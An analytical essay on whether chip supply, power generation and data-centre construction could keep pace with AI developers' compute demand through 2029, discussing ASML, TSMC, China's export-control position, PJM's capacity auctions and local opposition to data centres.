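Building extra machines raises total capacity slowly, because chipmakers keep machines for a decade or more and each year's new ones are a small part of those in use. If ASML made 10% more machines than planned in 2028, the extra 11 could supply chips for about three gigawatts a year, or 4% of what Patel expects the world to add. Upgrading machines already in use could do more, since raising the output of 300 machines by 10% would add as much capacity as 30 new ones.

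### Wafers

TSMC needs two to three years to build a chip factory, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the July *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

The factories that could relieve the shortage in 2027 and 2028 are therefore mostly already under construction. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometre production at a new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, and at one in Japan in 2028. After the October earnings call, Zhang (2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that TSMC had brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and added another Tainan factory for the first half of 2028. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under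 way by then. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it expects to double its output of 2-nanometre wafers in 2027, according to Yicai.

Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that TSMC still expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. In Yicai's account of the same call, however, Wei said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

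Park also reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 4–9% a year. AI chip production has grown much faster, partly by using factory space that previously made chips for phones and personal computers. Nvidia has become TSMC's largest customer, and Patel thinks this shift has gone about as far as it can. TSMC's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 supports this view: 66% came from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, and 22% from smartphones. If TSMC stopped making phone chips altogether and sold the space to computing customers at similar prices, their share of revenue would grow by a third, but this could happen only once. Patel's forecast for 2027 requires two thirds more new AI capacity than in 2026.

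Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7-nanometre production lines, which need far less EUV or none. Patel thinks this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but the chips would use more power, and a model would have to be spread over more of them, losing efficiency each time they passed data to one another.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. One stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory taking up the same space along the processor's edge moves at most about 0.13. But high-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data.

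SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the main makers of memory chips, lost money on them in 2023 and stopped building factories. Demand for AI memory was growing by 2024, but prices took about a year to reflect it, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. The new factories will not add much supply until late 2027 or 2028. Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips to get space sooner.

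Until then, AI companies can get more memory mainly by outbidding makers of consumer goods, which still accounted for more than half of memory demand in early 2026. SemiAnalysis projected in March that smartphone sales might drop from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500–600 million in 2027. The memory used in phones would fall by a smaller percentage than sales, because the lost sales would mostly be of cheap phones, which contain less memory.

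Chipmakers have begun ordering equipment in response to high prices. In April, ASML (2026) wrote that chipmakers were expanding faster, supported by long-term agreements with their customers. By July, ASML's memory business was growing by 75%, according to Statementdog. The growth comes from both expansion and new designs that use EUV for more layers, so memory output will rise by less than 75%.

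Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a competing technology that could take some of the work. Packaging also held back AI chips a few years ago, before a shortage of power became the main worry. Packaging chips is much simpler than making them, so manufacturers should be able to expand it faster, but a solved shortage can return when the rest of the industry grows, as this one did.

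The finished units go onto circuit boards and into servers. Many of the boards come from China, where Victory Giant is one of Nvidia's largest suppliers, so a trade dispute could interrupt American production even if every chip were ready. TSMC inspects the progress of its customers' data centres, including the server racks, to avoid making chips that would sit in a warehouse.

### Whether money can break the limit

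Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a shortage of mirrors and factories can last when compute earns so much. In his August interview with Dylan Patel, he used SemiAnalysis's model to estimate that about $6 billion spent on a chip factory, including $3–4 billion of equipment, buys enough capacity to make a gigawatt of chips every year. He assumed each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. After five years, the first year's chips have earned revenue for five years, the second year's for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years and $1.5 trillion. Even if the other companies involved took half of that, every dollar spent on the factory would have brought in more than $100.

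The calculation leaves out most of the investment. Five gigawatts also need about $250 billion of servers and networking, before counting buildings and power plants. The calculation's revenue figure of $100 billion per gigawatt is also well above the roughly $50–60 billion that Dylan Patel gives for Anthropic in 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $256 billion of spending yields $750 billion of revenue, or about three dollars for each dollar invested. Doubling the cost of the factories would raise total spending by little more than 2%, so developers could easily afford to pay suppliers to expand faster.

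Dylan Patel agrees that money will eventually increase production, but argues that the demand signal weakens along the supply chain. A developer knows how much compute it needs, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and each supplier further from the developer plans for less still, because earlier booms ended in busts. When he spoke in March, Zeiss did not think it would ever need to make mirrors for 100 machines a year. By August it did, and he thought the number needed was already higher. He said a $10 billion offer would change Zeiss's plans, but every other supplier would need a similar offer. He did not expect that before 2029, because the industry is short of capital. He expected developers to have revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, against total AI investment of about $2 trillion.

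Spending in 2026 fits this description. Capital expenditure at the four largest technology companies was 84% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. TSMC's budget for the year is $60–64 billion, roughly 50% more than in 2025, and ASML is increasing its EUV output by 30% for 2027. These figures compare spending with machine output, but the increases do get smaller further up the supply chain. However, within months of Patel's March forecast, ASML brought forward its plans for reaching 100 machines a year by two years. Dwarkesh Patel seems right that high profits can shift the limit. Dylan Patel also seems right about how long that takes, since the additional machines would arrive in 2028, too late for developers that automated their research in 2027.

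Rivalry can also make suppliers more sceptical of their customers' forecasts. Wei believes that each of his customers gives him an honest forecast, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". If three companies each expect to win half of a market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it, and TSMC would build too much if it met all three. In a closer race, more companies can reasonably expect to win, so TSMC has to discount their forecasts more.

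A company can make its forecast believable by paying in advance. Patel says TSMC's customers sign orders they can't cancel and sometimes pay deposits. Nvidia placed large orders earlier than its competitors, and he estimates it will have more than 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2027. Google asked for more capacity later, after it had agreed in 2025 to sell about a million of its own AI chips to Anthropic and then seen demand for its Gemini models jump. By then TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026.

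TSMC does not auction its capacity, so Google could not simply outbid the others. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much, but his customers could not survive that. He admitted to being jealous of a memory company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 86% compared with TSMC's 67.7%. When a manufacturer holds its price down, who gets the chips depends on early orders and long relationships. If two developers automated research in the same month, the next year's wafers would already be taken, mostly by Nvidia, and both developers would have to compete for what Nvidia sold.

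Paying for more mirrors has another drawback for a developer in a close race. ASML sells to every leading chipmaker, so the extra machines would help the developer's rivals too. Patel suggests that a buyer could avoid this by paying ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines two years later, but he doubts that ASML would agree.

### China's share of new compute

Access to finished chips is also very uneven between countries. The United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less compute than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. South Korea, home to two of the three large memory makers, had no major publicly known cluster.

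China has fallen much further behind the United States in adding AI compute since 2022. Dylan Patel estimates that China added 30–35% of the world's new AI compute that year and the United States added 45–50%. In 2026 the American share of new capacity is about 70%, measured in watts, and China's is below 10%. American export controls explain part of the change, as does American investors' greater willingness to put huge sums into young AI companies.

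Epoch AI compared two of the largest sites in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The obstacle is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less computing per watt. This result is consistent with China's small share of new capacity, though two sites are too few to establish the ratio between the countries' total capacity.

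Chinese chipmakers have no EUV machines, so they make 7-nanometre chips with ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines, which have to expose the finest layers several times. Patel says that in 2026 China still relied mostly on smuggled chips, chips that TSMC had made without knowing the buyers were acting for Huawei, and memory from Samsung. He expects domestic production to grow in 2027 and especially in 2028, when Chinese factories might supply 5–10 gigawatts of chips.

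Some Chinese developers can already move part of their work to domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving a small, fast model is easier than training a large one or running thousands of experiments, so this does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia in research. But serving customers with Huawei's chips leaves DeepSeek more Nvidia chips for research.

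### The controls on remote access

Export controls on chips left Chinese companies able to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

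Losing access to rented chips could slow some developers considerably. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. A company lobbying against a rule has reason to exaggerate the harm, but also to reassure its investors.

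On December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. Patel also mentions the MATCH Act, a bill on exports of chipmaking equipment. Equipment controls would do more than chip controls to limit what China could make in 2029, but they would take longer to have an effect because factories could keep using the machines they have.

The remote-access rule will do little to ease the shortage elsewhere. Patel estimates that leading Chinese developers each have 100–200 megawatts of compute, except ByteDance, which has much more. If five companies in that range gave up all their chips, other customers would gain at most one gigawatt, about 3% of what the world added in 2026. Over several years the controls could increase world production, because they give China a reason to build a second supply chain that does not compete for TSMC's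 wafers.

### Whether Chinese developers would arrive late

The argument that export controls will work is that a developer with far less compute can run far fewer automated researchers and experiments, even if its model is equally good. Anthropic should have more than five gigawatts at the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much as a Chinese developer with 200 megawatts. If that developer tripled its compute every year, it would need about three years to reach five gigawatts. Dwarkesh Patel, who had been unsure about export controls, concluded from these figures that they could be a notable success if automation came soon.

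Chinese developers have so far done much better than one would expect from their compute. Their best models trail by months, whereas a company with a twenty-fifth of the compute would be years behind if progress depended mainly on the number of chips. Dylan Patel thinks the difference in compute does not matter much yet. A leading Chinese company that stopped everything else could just about match the computing capacity that Anthropic used to pre-train Mythos, and a follower can skip many experiments by drawing on the leaders' published research and models.

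That advantage would shrink if the leaders stopped releasing their best models. A Chinese developer would then have to make more of the discoveries itself, at the same time as abundant automated research labour made experiment compute more valuable. Its success with few chips in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it could keep up after the leaders automated their research.

China might also close the compute gap itself. Patel calls it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, including some foreign chips. He points out that China's chip industry receives more subsidies than the rest of the world's combined. If most of the chips were domestic, he would count the 50 gigawatts as only about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

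This forecast is hard to reconcile with his others. He expects the whole world to add 90–100 gigawatts in 2029, so if China added 50, everyone else would add less than in 2028. Chinese factories would also have to increase production from 5–10 gigawatts of chips in 2028 to several times that in 2029, unless foreign chips made up a large part of the total. Fifty gigawatts is better understood as what China might add if nearly everything went well.

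Much therefore depends on when research automation arrives. Patel expects China to have at most 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, much of it using weaker chips and divided among several companies. If American developers finished automating research by then, a Chinese rival would probably lack the compute to compete on equal terms, unless research turned out to need few experiments. By the early 2030s the controls might matter much less. Patel expects China to make its own deep-ultraviolet machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, and to have working EUV machines that it can't yet mass-produce. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production.

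## How fast power and data centres can be built

A developer can't use new chips until it has a data centre with enough power to run them. In the United States, a modern data centre can open within three years of breaking ground, but utilities routinely take five to more than ten years to supply it with power, according to the trade site MarketScale, which cites Fortune. Companies that move faster have usually found spare capacity on the grid or used their own power plants, and both are harder to do when several rivals try at once.

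### What a one-gigawatt site needs

A data centre's size can be given as IT power, the most electricity its computing hardware can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless there is better evidence about a site. A site with a gigawatt of IT power would therefore need 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts of supply. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt serves about a million American homes.

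Land is seldom the main obstacle. The property tracker Cleanview lists xAI's Colossus 2, which has a planned capacity of 1,563 megawatts, as covering only 100 acres. Cooling takes up much of the space outside the building. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers for about 200 megawatts, so a gigawatt would need roughly 600.

A grid connection needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and buyers have often waited two years or more. The International Energy Agency expects AI to strain this supply chain further, because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Builders also need electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years, so a company in a hurry has to hire them away from other projects.

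| Part of the work | Usual time | How builders shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| New power from a utility | 5 to more than 10 years | Finding spare grid capacity, accepting interruptions or generating on site |
| Building, from breaking ground to operation | Under 3 years | Reusing a warehouse or factory |
| Large transformers | Often 2 years or more | Ordering early or taking over an existing substation |
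| Fitting out, from finished roof to first operation | About 5 months | Opening one hall at a time |

The five months for fitting out is Epoch AI's default assumption when it dates a site from satellite images. For a whole project, from approval to the first running chips, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate an average of 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. The American average is much shorter than the wait for new utility power because it includes sites with their own generators and because companies choose places such as Texas where they can build quickly. It is a poor guide to how long the next site would take once the good locations have gone. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50–60% of data-centre projects to miss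 the one-to-two-year schedules their developers are counting on.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would reduce its value by $543 million, or about 5.5%. Doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site would reduce it by less, $441 million. At the same rate, a year's delay would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $5.4 billion. The cost to a developer in a close race could be much higher, because the model treats most of the lost revenue as postponed, while a developer that falls behind may never get those customers back.

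### Colossus 2 from bare ground to 946 megawatts

Colossus 2 in Memphis is the best-documented example of fast construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs its history from satellite and drone images, the site's cooling equipment and SpaceX's stock-market filing.

| Date | Progress | IT power | Estimated cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing begins beside an existing building | 0 | n/a |
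| September 8, 2025 | Chillers and batteries in place, gas turbines not fully connected | 0 | n/a |
| October 19, 2025 | First cluster of about 110,000 chips running | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | Second cluster of about 110,000 chips running | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips running | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

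The first chips at xAI's Colossus 2 were running less than eight months after work began, and the site had nearly a gigawatt of IT power within sixteen months. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* dates the first 200 megawatts to six months after xAI bought the building in March 2025, about a month earlier than the start date above.

xAI saved time by starting with a million-square-foot warehouse, so it did not have to wait for a roof. It also put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, in Epoch AI's view. CRE Daily calls this sidestepping the permitting rules and reports a growing backlash from regulators and environmentalists. The cooling came in blocks, so each cluster could start while builders were still working on the next.

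Even this project ran behind Epoch AI's forecast that its facility power would pass a gigawatt in February 2026. Assuming facility power is 1.4 times IT power, the site had about 690 megawatts in early April and 1,320 in mid-June, so it passed a gigawatt two to four months late. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts. About one in five of Epoch AI's estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of these three sites is uncertain.

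Several companies can now build sites of nearly a gigawatt in one to two years. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running at more than 200 megawatts by December. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Energy over a year and capacity at the peak

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. The grid must also have a gigawatt of capacity free when other demand peaks, perhaps on a hot afternoon or a freezing morning. Most grids could supply much more energy over a year than they do, and come close to running out of capacity for only a few hours.

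Suppose a region has 100 gigawatts of dependable capacity and its demand exceeds 95 gigawatts for 50 hours a year. If data centres that draw 5 gigawatts want power at every hour, the region needs 5 gigawatts of new plants. If they agree to switch off or use their own supply during those 50 hours, the existing plants are enough. The data centres give up at most 0.6% of their annual energy.

Losing 50 hours of operation a year to power interruptions would cost a data centre much less than waiting a year for a connection. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a one-gigawatt site would earn about $24 billion a year and lose about $140 million in 50 hours. A one-year delay would cost about as much as 40 years of such interruptions.

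With batteries, the data centre can avoid even that loss. A site with 1.3 gigawatts of facility power needs 5.2 gigawatt-hours of storage to run through a four-hour peak, and the batteries can recharge overnight. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Many will instead be there to absorb swings in demand before they disturb the grid, because the servers in an AI data centre can repeatedly change their load by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

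Flexible connections do not help if the power line to the site is too small. The hours of interruption also increase as more data centres accept the same terms. If another 10 gigawatts joined the region in the example, demand would exceed capacity far more often, and batteries built for a four-hour peak might run out. Flexible connections could therefore get the first several sites open years earlier, but the region would still need new power plants for the rest.

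Grid operators have begun to offer faster connections to data centres that accept supply cuts at agreed times. The IEA recommends these "non-firm" connections, and the consultancy EY also sees flexible demand as a way for data centres to get power sooner in crowded markets.

### The shortfall at PJM

PJM Interconnection runs the largest American grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. The latest auction, in July 2026, covered the year starting in June 2028. PJM secured 149,182 megawatts, 6,831 short of its requirement, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 megawatts short, the first shortfall in PJM's history.

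These megawatts are adjusted for how reliably each plant performs when the system is under most strain. The requirement includes a reserve of 20% above expected peak demand, enough that PJM would run short only about once in ten years, but PJM got 14.7%. The 6,831-megawatt shortfall therefore means a thinner reserve and a higher risk of blackouts, not that PJM expects to leave that much demand without power.

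Data centres account for much of the growth. Utility Dive reported that PJM raised its demand forecast for the previous auction by 5,250 megawatts, almost entirely because of data centres. According to the R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays*, PJM's independent market monitor attributes 46.2% of the increase over the last four auctions to data centres and the rest to electric heating, transport, industry and new homes.

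The auctions are a useful test of whether high prices bring new supply. The price rose more than elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29. Yet the July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous auction and about half of what a one-gigawatt data centre needs.

Removing the regulators' $325 price cap on the day of the auction would have closed less than a fifth of the gap, because sellers offered only 1,277 megawatts more than PJM bought. PJM acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment, and expectations of higher prices might have attracted more offers, but few companies could have built a plant in time. PJM held the auction 23 months before the capacity was due, when the normal lead time is more than three years. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that projects in the region were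 still struggling with permits, financing and a shortage of gas turbines.

High prices do little to discourage data centres. At $325 per megawatt-day, a site that needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity pays about $119 million a year, or half a percent of the $24 billion it might earn. The same price is a much heavier burden on households and factories.

PJM is now trying to match supply and demand by other means. PJM (2026) announced plans for a "backstop" purchase of capacity, a faster connection process for up to ten large power projects, and a "connect and manage" scheme under which data centres could join the grid if they used less power when supplies were tight. It has also begun helping large customers sign contracts with new power plants, often for ten years or more. These contracts give power companies the same assurance that a developer's long lease gives a data centre's builder. The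 next auction is due in December 2026.

### Bringing a power plant to the site

The most common way to power a data centre without relying on the grid is to burn gas on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre draws. A site with a gigawatt of IT power would therefore need about 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts of generators.

Developers can afford generators for their sites. Moody's estimates that American data centres will need 45 gigawatts of new generation through 2030, more than 30 of it from gas, at a cost of $110 billion (The Straits Times, *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows*, 2026). That is about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, so the generators for a one-gigawatt site would cost roughly $4–6 billion. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply a total cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt. The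 generators would recover their cost if they let the site open about a year earlier.

Electricity prices matter little to AI developers because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing power. In Texas, wholesale electricity sells for $30–40 per megawatt-hour, well below the $78–100 that would attract new gas plants, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. Paying $100 instead of $40 would add about $680 million a year to the bill of a site drawing 1.3 gigawatts. That would raise costs by about 5% for a developer that rents the site's computing capacity for $13 billion a year. Ordinary Texan customers have no reason to pay so much, so builders of new gas plants need contracts with data centres.

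The harder limit is the supply of turbines. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If those figures refer to generator capacity, the generators would supply six to seventeen one-gigawatt sites. ITPro reports that more than 90 gigawatts of generation next to data centres is waiting in American connection queues, several times what the IEA expects from on-site gas.

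Fast changes in AI workloads can also damage turbines and engines, so owners add batteries, which wear out quickly with this use. ITPro's report concludes that only the richest and most technically capable companies can manage on-site power. The likely winners of a race to automate research fit that description, but they would all be bidding for the same turbines.

| Source | Speed | Cost | Scale and limits |
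|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grid, with interruptions | Fastest where lines have room | Low | Runs out as more sites connect |
| New grid supply | 5 to more than 10 years | Shared with other customers | Largest in the long run |
| Gas turbines on site | Months with turbines in hand, years without | $4–6 billion for a one-gigawatt site | 15–27 GW by 2030 |
| Fuel cells | Months, in factory-made units | Usually above turbines | Depends on factory output and gas supply |
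| Batteries | Months | Falling, but they only store energy | 20–25 GW by 2030 |
| Solar | One to two years after permits | Cheap per unit of energy | Needs much land, and storage or backup |
| New nuclear | About a decade | Highest | Very large, but mostly after 2030 |

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. A builder can add them a few megawatts at a time, which suits a data centre that opens in stages. They also produce less air pollution than turbines.

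Solar panels are quick to install but produce only about a quarter of their rated output on average. Matching the annual energy use of a site that draws 1.3 gigawatts would take about 5.2 gigawatts of panels on roughly 26,000 to 36,000 acres, hundreds of times the area of Colossus 2. The site would still need batteries or gas at night. In PJM's auction, solar made up only 1% of the committed capacity because it contributes so little when the system is most at risk. Solar can still save a lot of fuel when combined with gas. The report *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* argues for such combinations and calls it a myth that each data centre needs a matching power plant.

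Nuclear plants run day and night and supply 20% of PJM's capacity. But the last two reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about a decade to build and cost roughly $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but few are suitable. No one has yet shown that small modular reactors, whose parts would be made in factories, can be built quickly in the United States.

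### Whether demand is ten times supply

According to Arshad, the power going to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while the capacity of the American grid has grown by 2%. The insurance broker Howden compared growth rates to produce the tenfold figure that TechRadar reported in November 2026. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* wrongly states that American data centres' demand for power currently exceeds supply ten times over, which would leave nine tenths of them without electricity.

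Growth rates alone don't show whether there is a shortage, because data centres started from a small base. They took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At 19% annual growth, they take up a little under 1% more of the grid's capacity each year, or about half of what the grid adds. The other half is available for other customers and for replacing capacity lost when old plants close.

If the same rates continued for five more years, data centres would take nearly 11% of grid capacity, and their growth alone would use all the capacity added to the grid. Howden calculates that to keep their share at 5% until 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 gigawatts, from outside the grid. It considers this unlikely. The calculation also implies total data centre demand of about 190 gigawatts, roughly 40% above the 134.4 gigawatts that S&P Global (2025) forecast for 2030.

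Forecasts differ this much because nobody knows how many of the planned data centres will open. One research firm raised its estimate for 2035 by 83% between December and July, from about 106 gigawatts to 194, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). The December estimate was lower than S&P Global's forecast for 2030.

Some planned demand is speculative. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counts 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 that have not begun construction. Some demand is also counted more than once, because a company that wants one data centre may ask three utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. The same data centre then appears in three forecasts. Utilities rarely name the customers making these requests, so the double counting is hard to measure. The IEA adds that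 data centre operators often request larger connections than they need at first and fill them gradually.

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA's latest count found 93 large "AI factories" under construction, with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, an increase equivalent to 53 gigawatts running all the time.

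Dylan Patel forecasts that the world will add 150 gigawatts of AI capacity between 2026 and 2028. At 60% of full power, that capacity would use about 790 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the growth the IEA expects by 2030. Patel may be counting many smaller sites that satellites miss, and the IEA may be underestimating how fast companies can get around bottlenecks. But Patel's forecast also looks high compared with that of S&P Global, which expects American demand to grow by only about 32 gigawatts from 2026 to 2028. If the IEA's forecast is more accurate, shortages of electricity and buildings will limit AI well before the shortage of chipmaking machines does.

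Electricity supply is under strain even without the factor of ten. In a Capgemini survey (2026), 77% of electricity companies feared that data-centre demand would grow faster than they could expand supply, and 68% expected shortages in some regions. The strain is local and concentrated in peak hours, so a national average can hide it and a national ratio exaggerates it.

### Permission to build

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) gives Harwood, North Dakota, as the only exception and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. The result fits a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer, in which 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

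The worry that data centres raise household bills has some basis. According to Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale costs make up 30–50% of a household's bill, so a 20% increase would add 6–10% if suppliers passed it on in full. Across four grids, data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

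Electricity prices do not have to rise. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can lower everyone's costs by helping to pay for existing plants and lines, if the grid has power to spare. Regulators can also make data centres pay for the upgrades they need. Such rules would do little to deter developers, who would rather spend a few hundred million dollars more than wait a few extra months.

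Water use and air pollution are harder to solve with money, partly because reducing one can increase the other. Dry coolers like those at Colossus 2 use less water than evaporative cooling but more electricity, and at a site with its own turbines that means burning more gas near people's homes.

A local ban usually leads a company to look for another county for its project. The delay costs the company money but does not reduce the number of data centres in the country. Some bans do not affect the project that provoked them. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres, but Epoch AI still counts the OpenAI site there among the seven in its Stargate programme. That site also has a substation, which would be difficult to replace elsewhere. Companies sometimes change their plans without any ban, as OpenAI did when it dropped a planned expansion at Abilene.

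State measures can delay more capacity at once. *The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026 and that Texas governor Greg Abbott froze new data centres in August. Texas matters far more to developers than New York. S&P Global (2026) expected Texas data centres to draw 13.5 gigawatts from the grid in 2026, up 36% in a year, and quick construction there helps explain why building a data centre takes only 24 months on average in the United States. A long freeze in Texas would send companies to states where they would probably wait longer for power.

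Other states have set conditions instead. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed strict requirements on new data centres a year after boasting of a large Amazon investment. Some states now require companies to supply their own power, as Delaware did in August. This protects other customers, but if many states did the same, more developers would have to queue for turbines. Each project could still find a site, but turbine production would limit how many could open. PJM's rules could have a similar effect across 13 states, because a company can't escape them by moving to the next county.

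Only a national measure would stop developers from building elsewhere in the country. A bill in Congress would impose a moratorium, and Democrats won both chambers in November. But the White House calls the AI race a national imperative, so President Trump would probably veto the bill. Anthropic has instead asked the federal government to ease permits and, if national security requires it, order utilities to connect certain sites.

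A developer that had to build outside the United States would have few equally fast options. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that building is slightly quicker in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, but they warn that the war in the Middle East could delay projects there, perhaps by as much as a year and a half.

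## Whether infrastructure would keep pace with automated research

"Keep pace" can mean that new computing power arrives as fast as it has in recent years, that developers can buy as much of it as they want, or that it grows as fast as software improves. One of these can be true without the others. In 2028, for example, the world's stock of chips might grow at close to the recent rate while OpenAI and Anthropic still get far less computing power than they want, and software at either company might improve faster than any chip plant could expand its output.

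### The recent rate of growth

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because recent chips make up most of the total. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July.

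Dylan Patel's forecast of 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, 2027 and 2028 also implies slower growth in watts, with additions growing 1.67-fold in 2027 and 1.4-fold in 2028. To stay on the 2.5-fold path, new chips would have to do 1.5 times as much computing per watt in 2027 as in 2026, and 1.8 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. Computing per watt across OpenAI's stock of chips rose by only about a third a year between 2023 and 2025, by Epoch AI's conversion. At that rate, additions of computing power would grow 2.2-fold and then 1.9-fold. But Patel puts the gain from one generation of chips to the next at three- to fivefold. If generations are two years apart, that is 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year, enough to keep additions near or above the recent path. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed, which may miss some of the gains that newer systems make on real work.

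Financing may be harder to sustain than chip design, because some of the largest cloud companies have begun to spend more than their operations bring in, as Epoch AI projected in June. But earlier forecasts of compute growth were too low. Dean expected the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, and it roughly tripled in 2025.

### What rival developers want to buy

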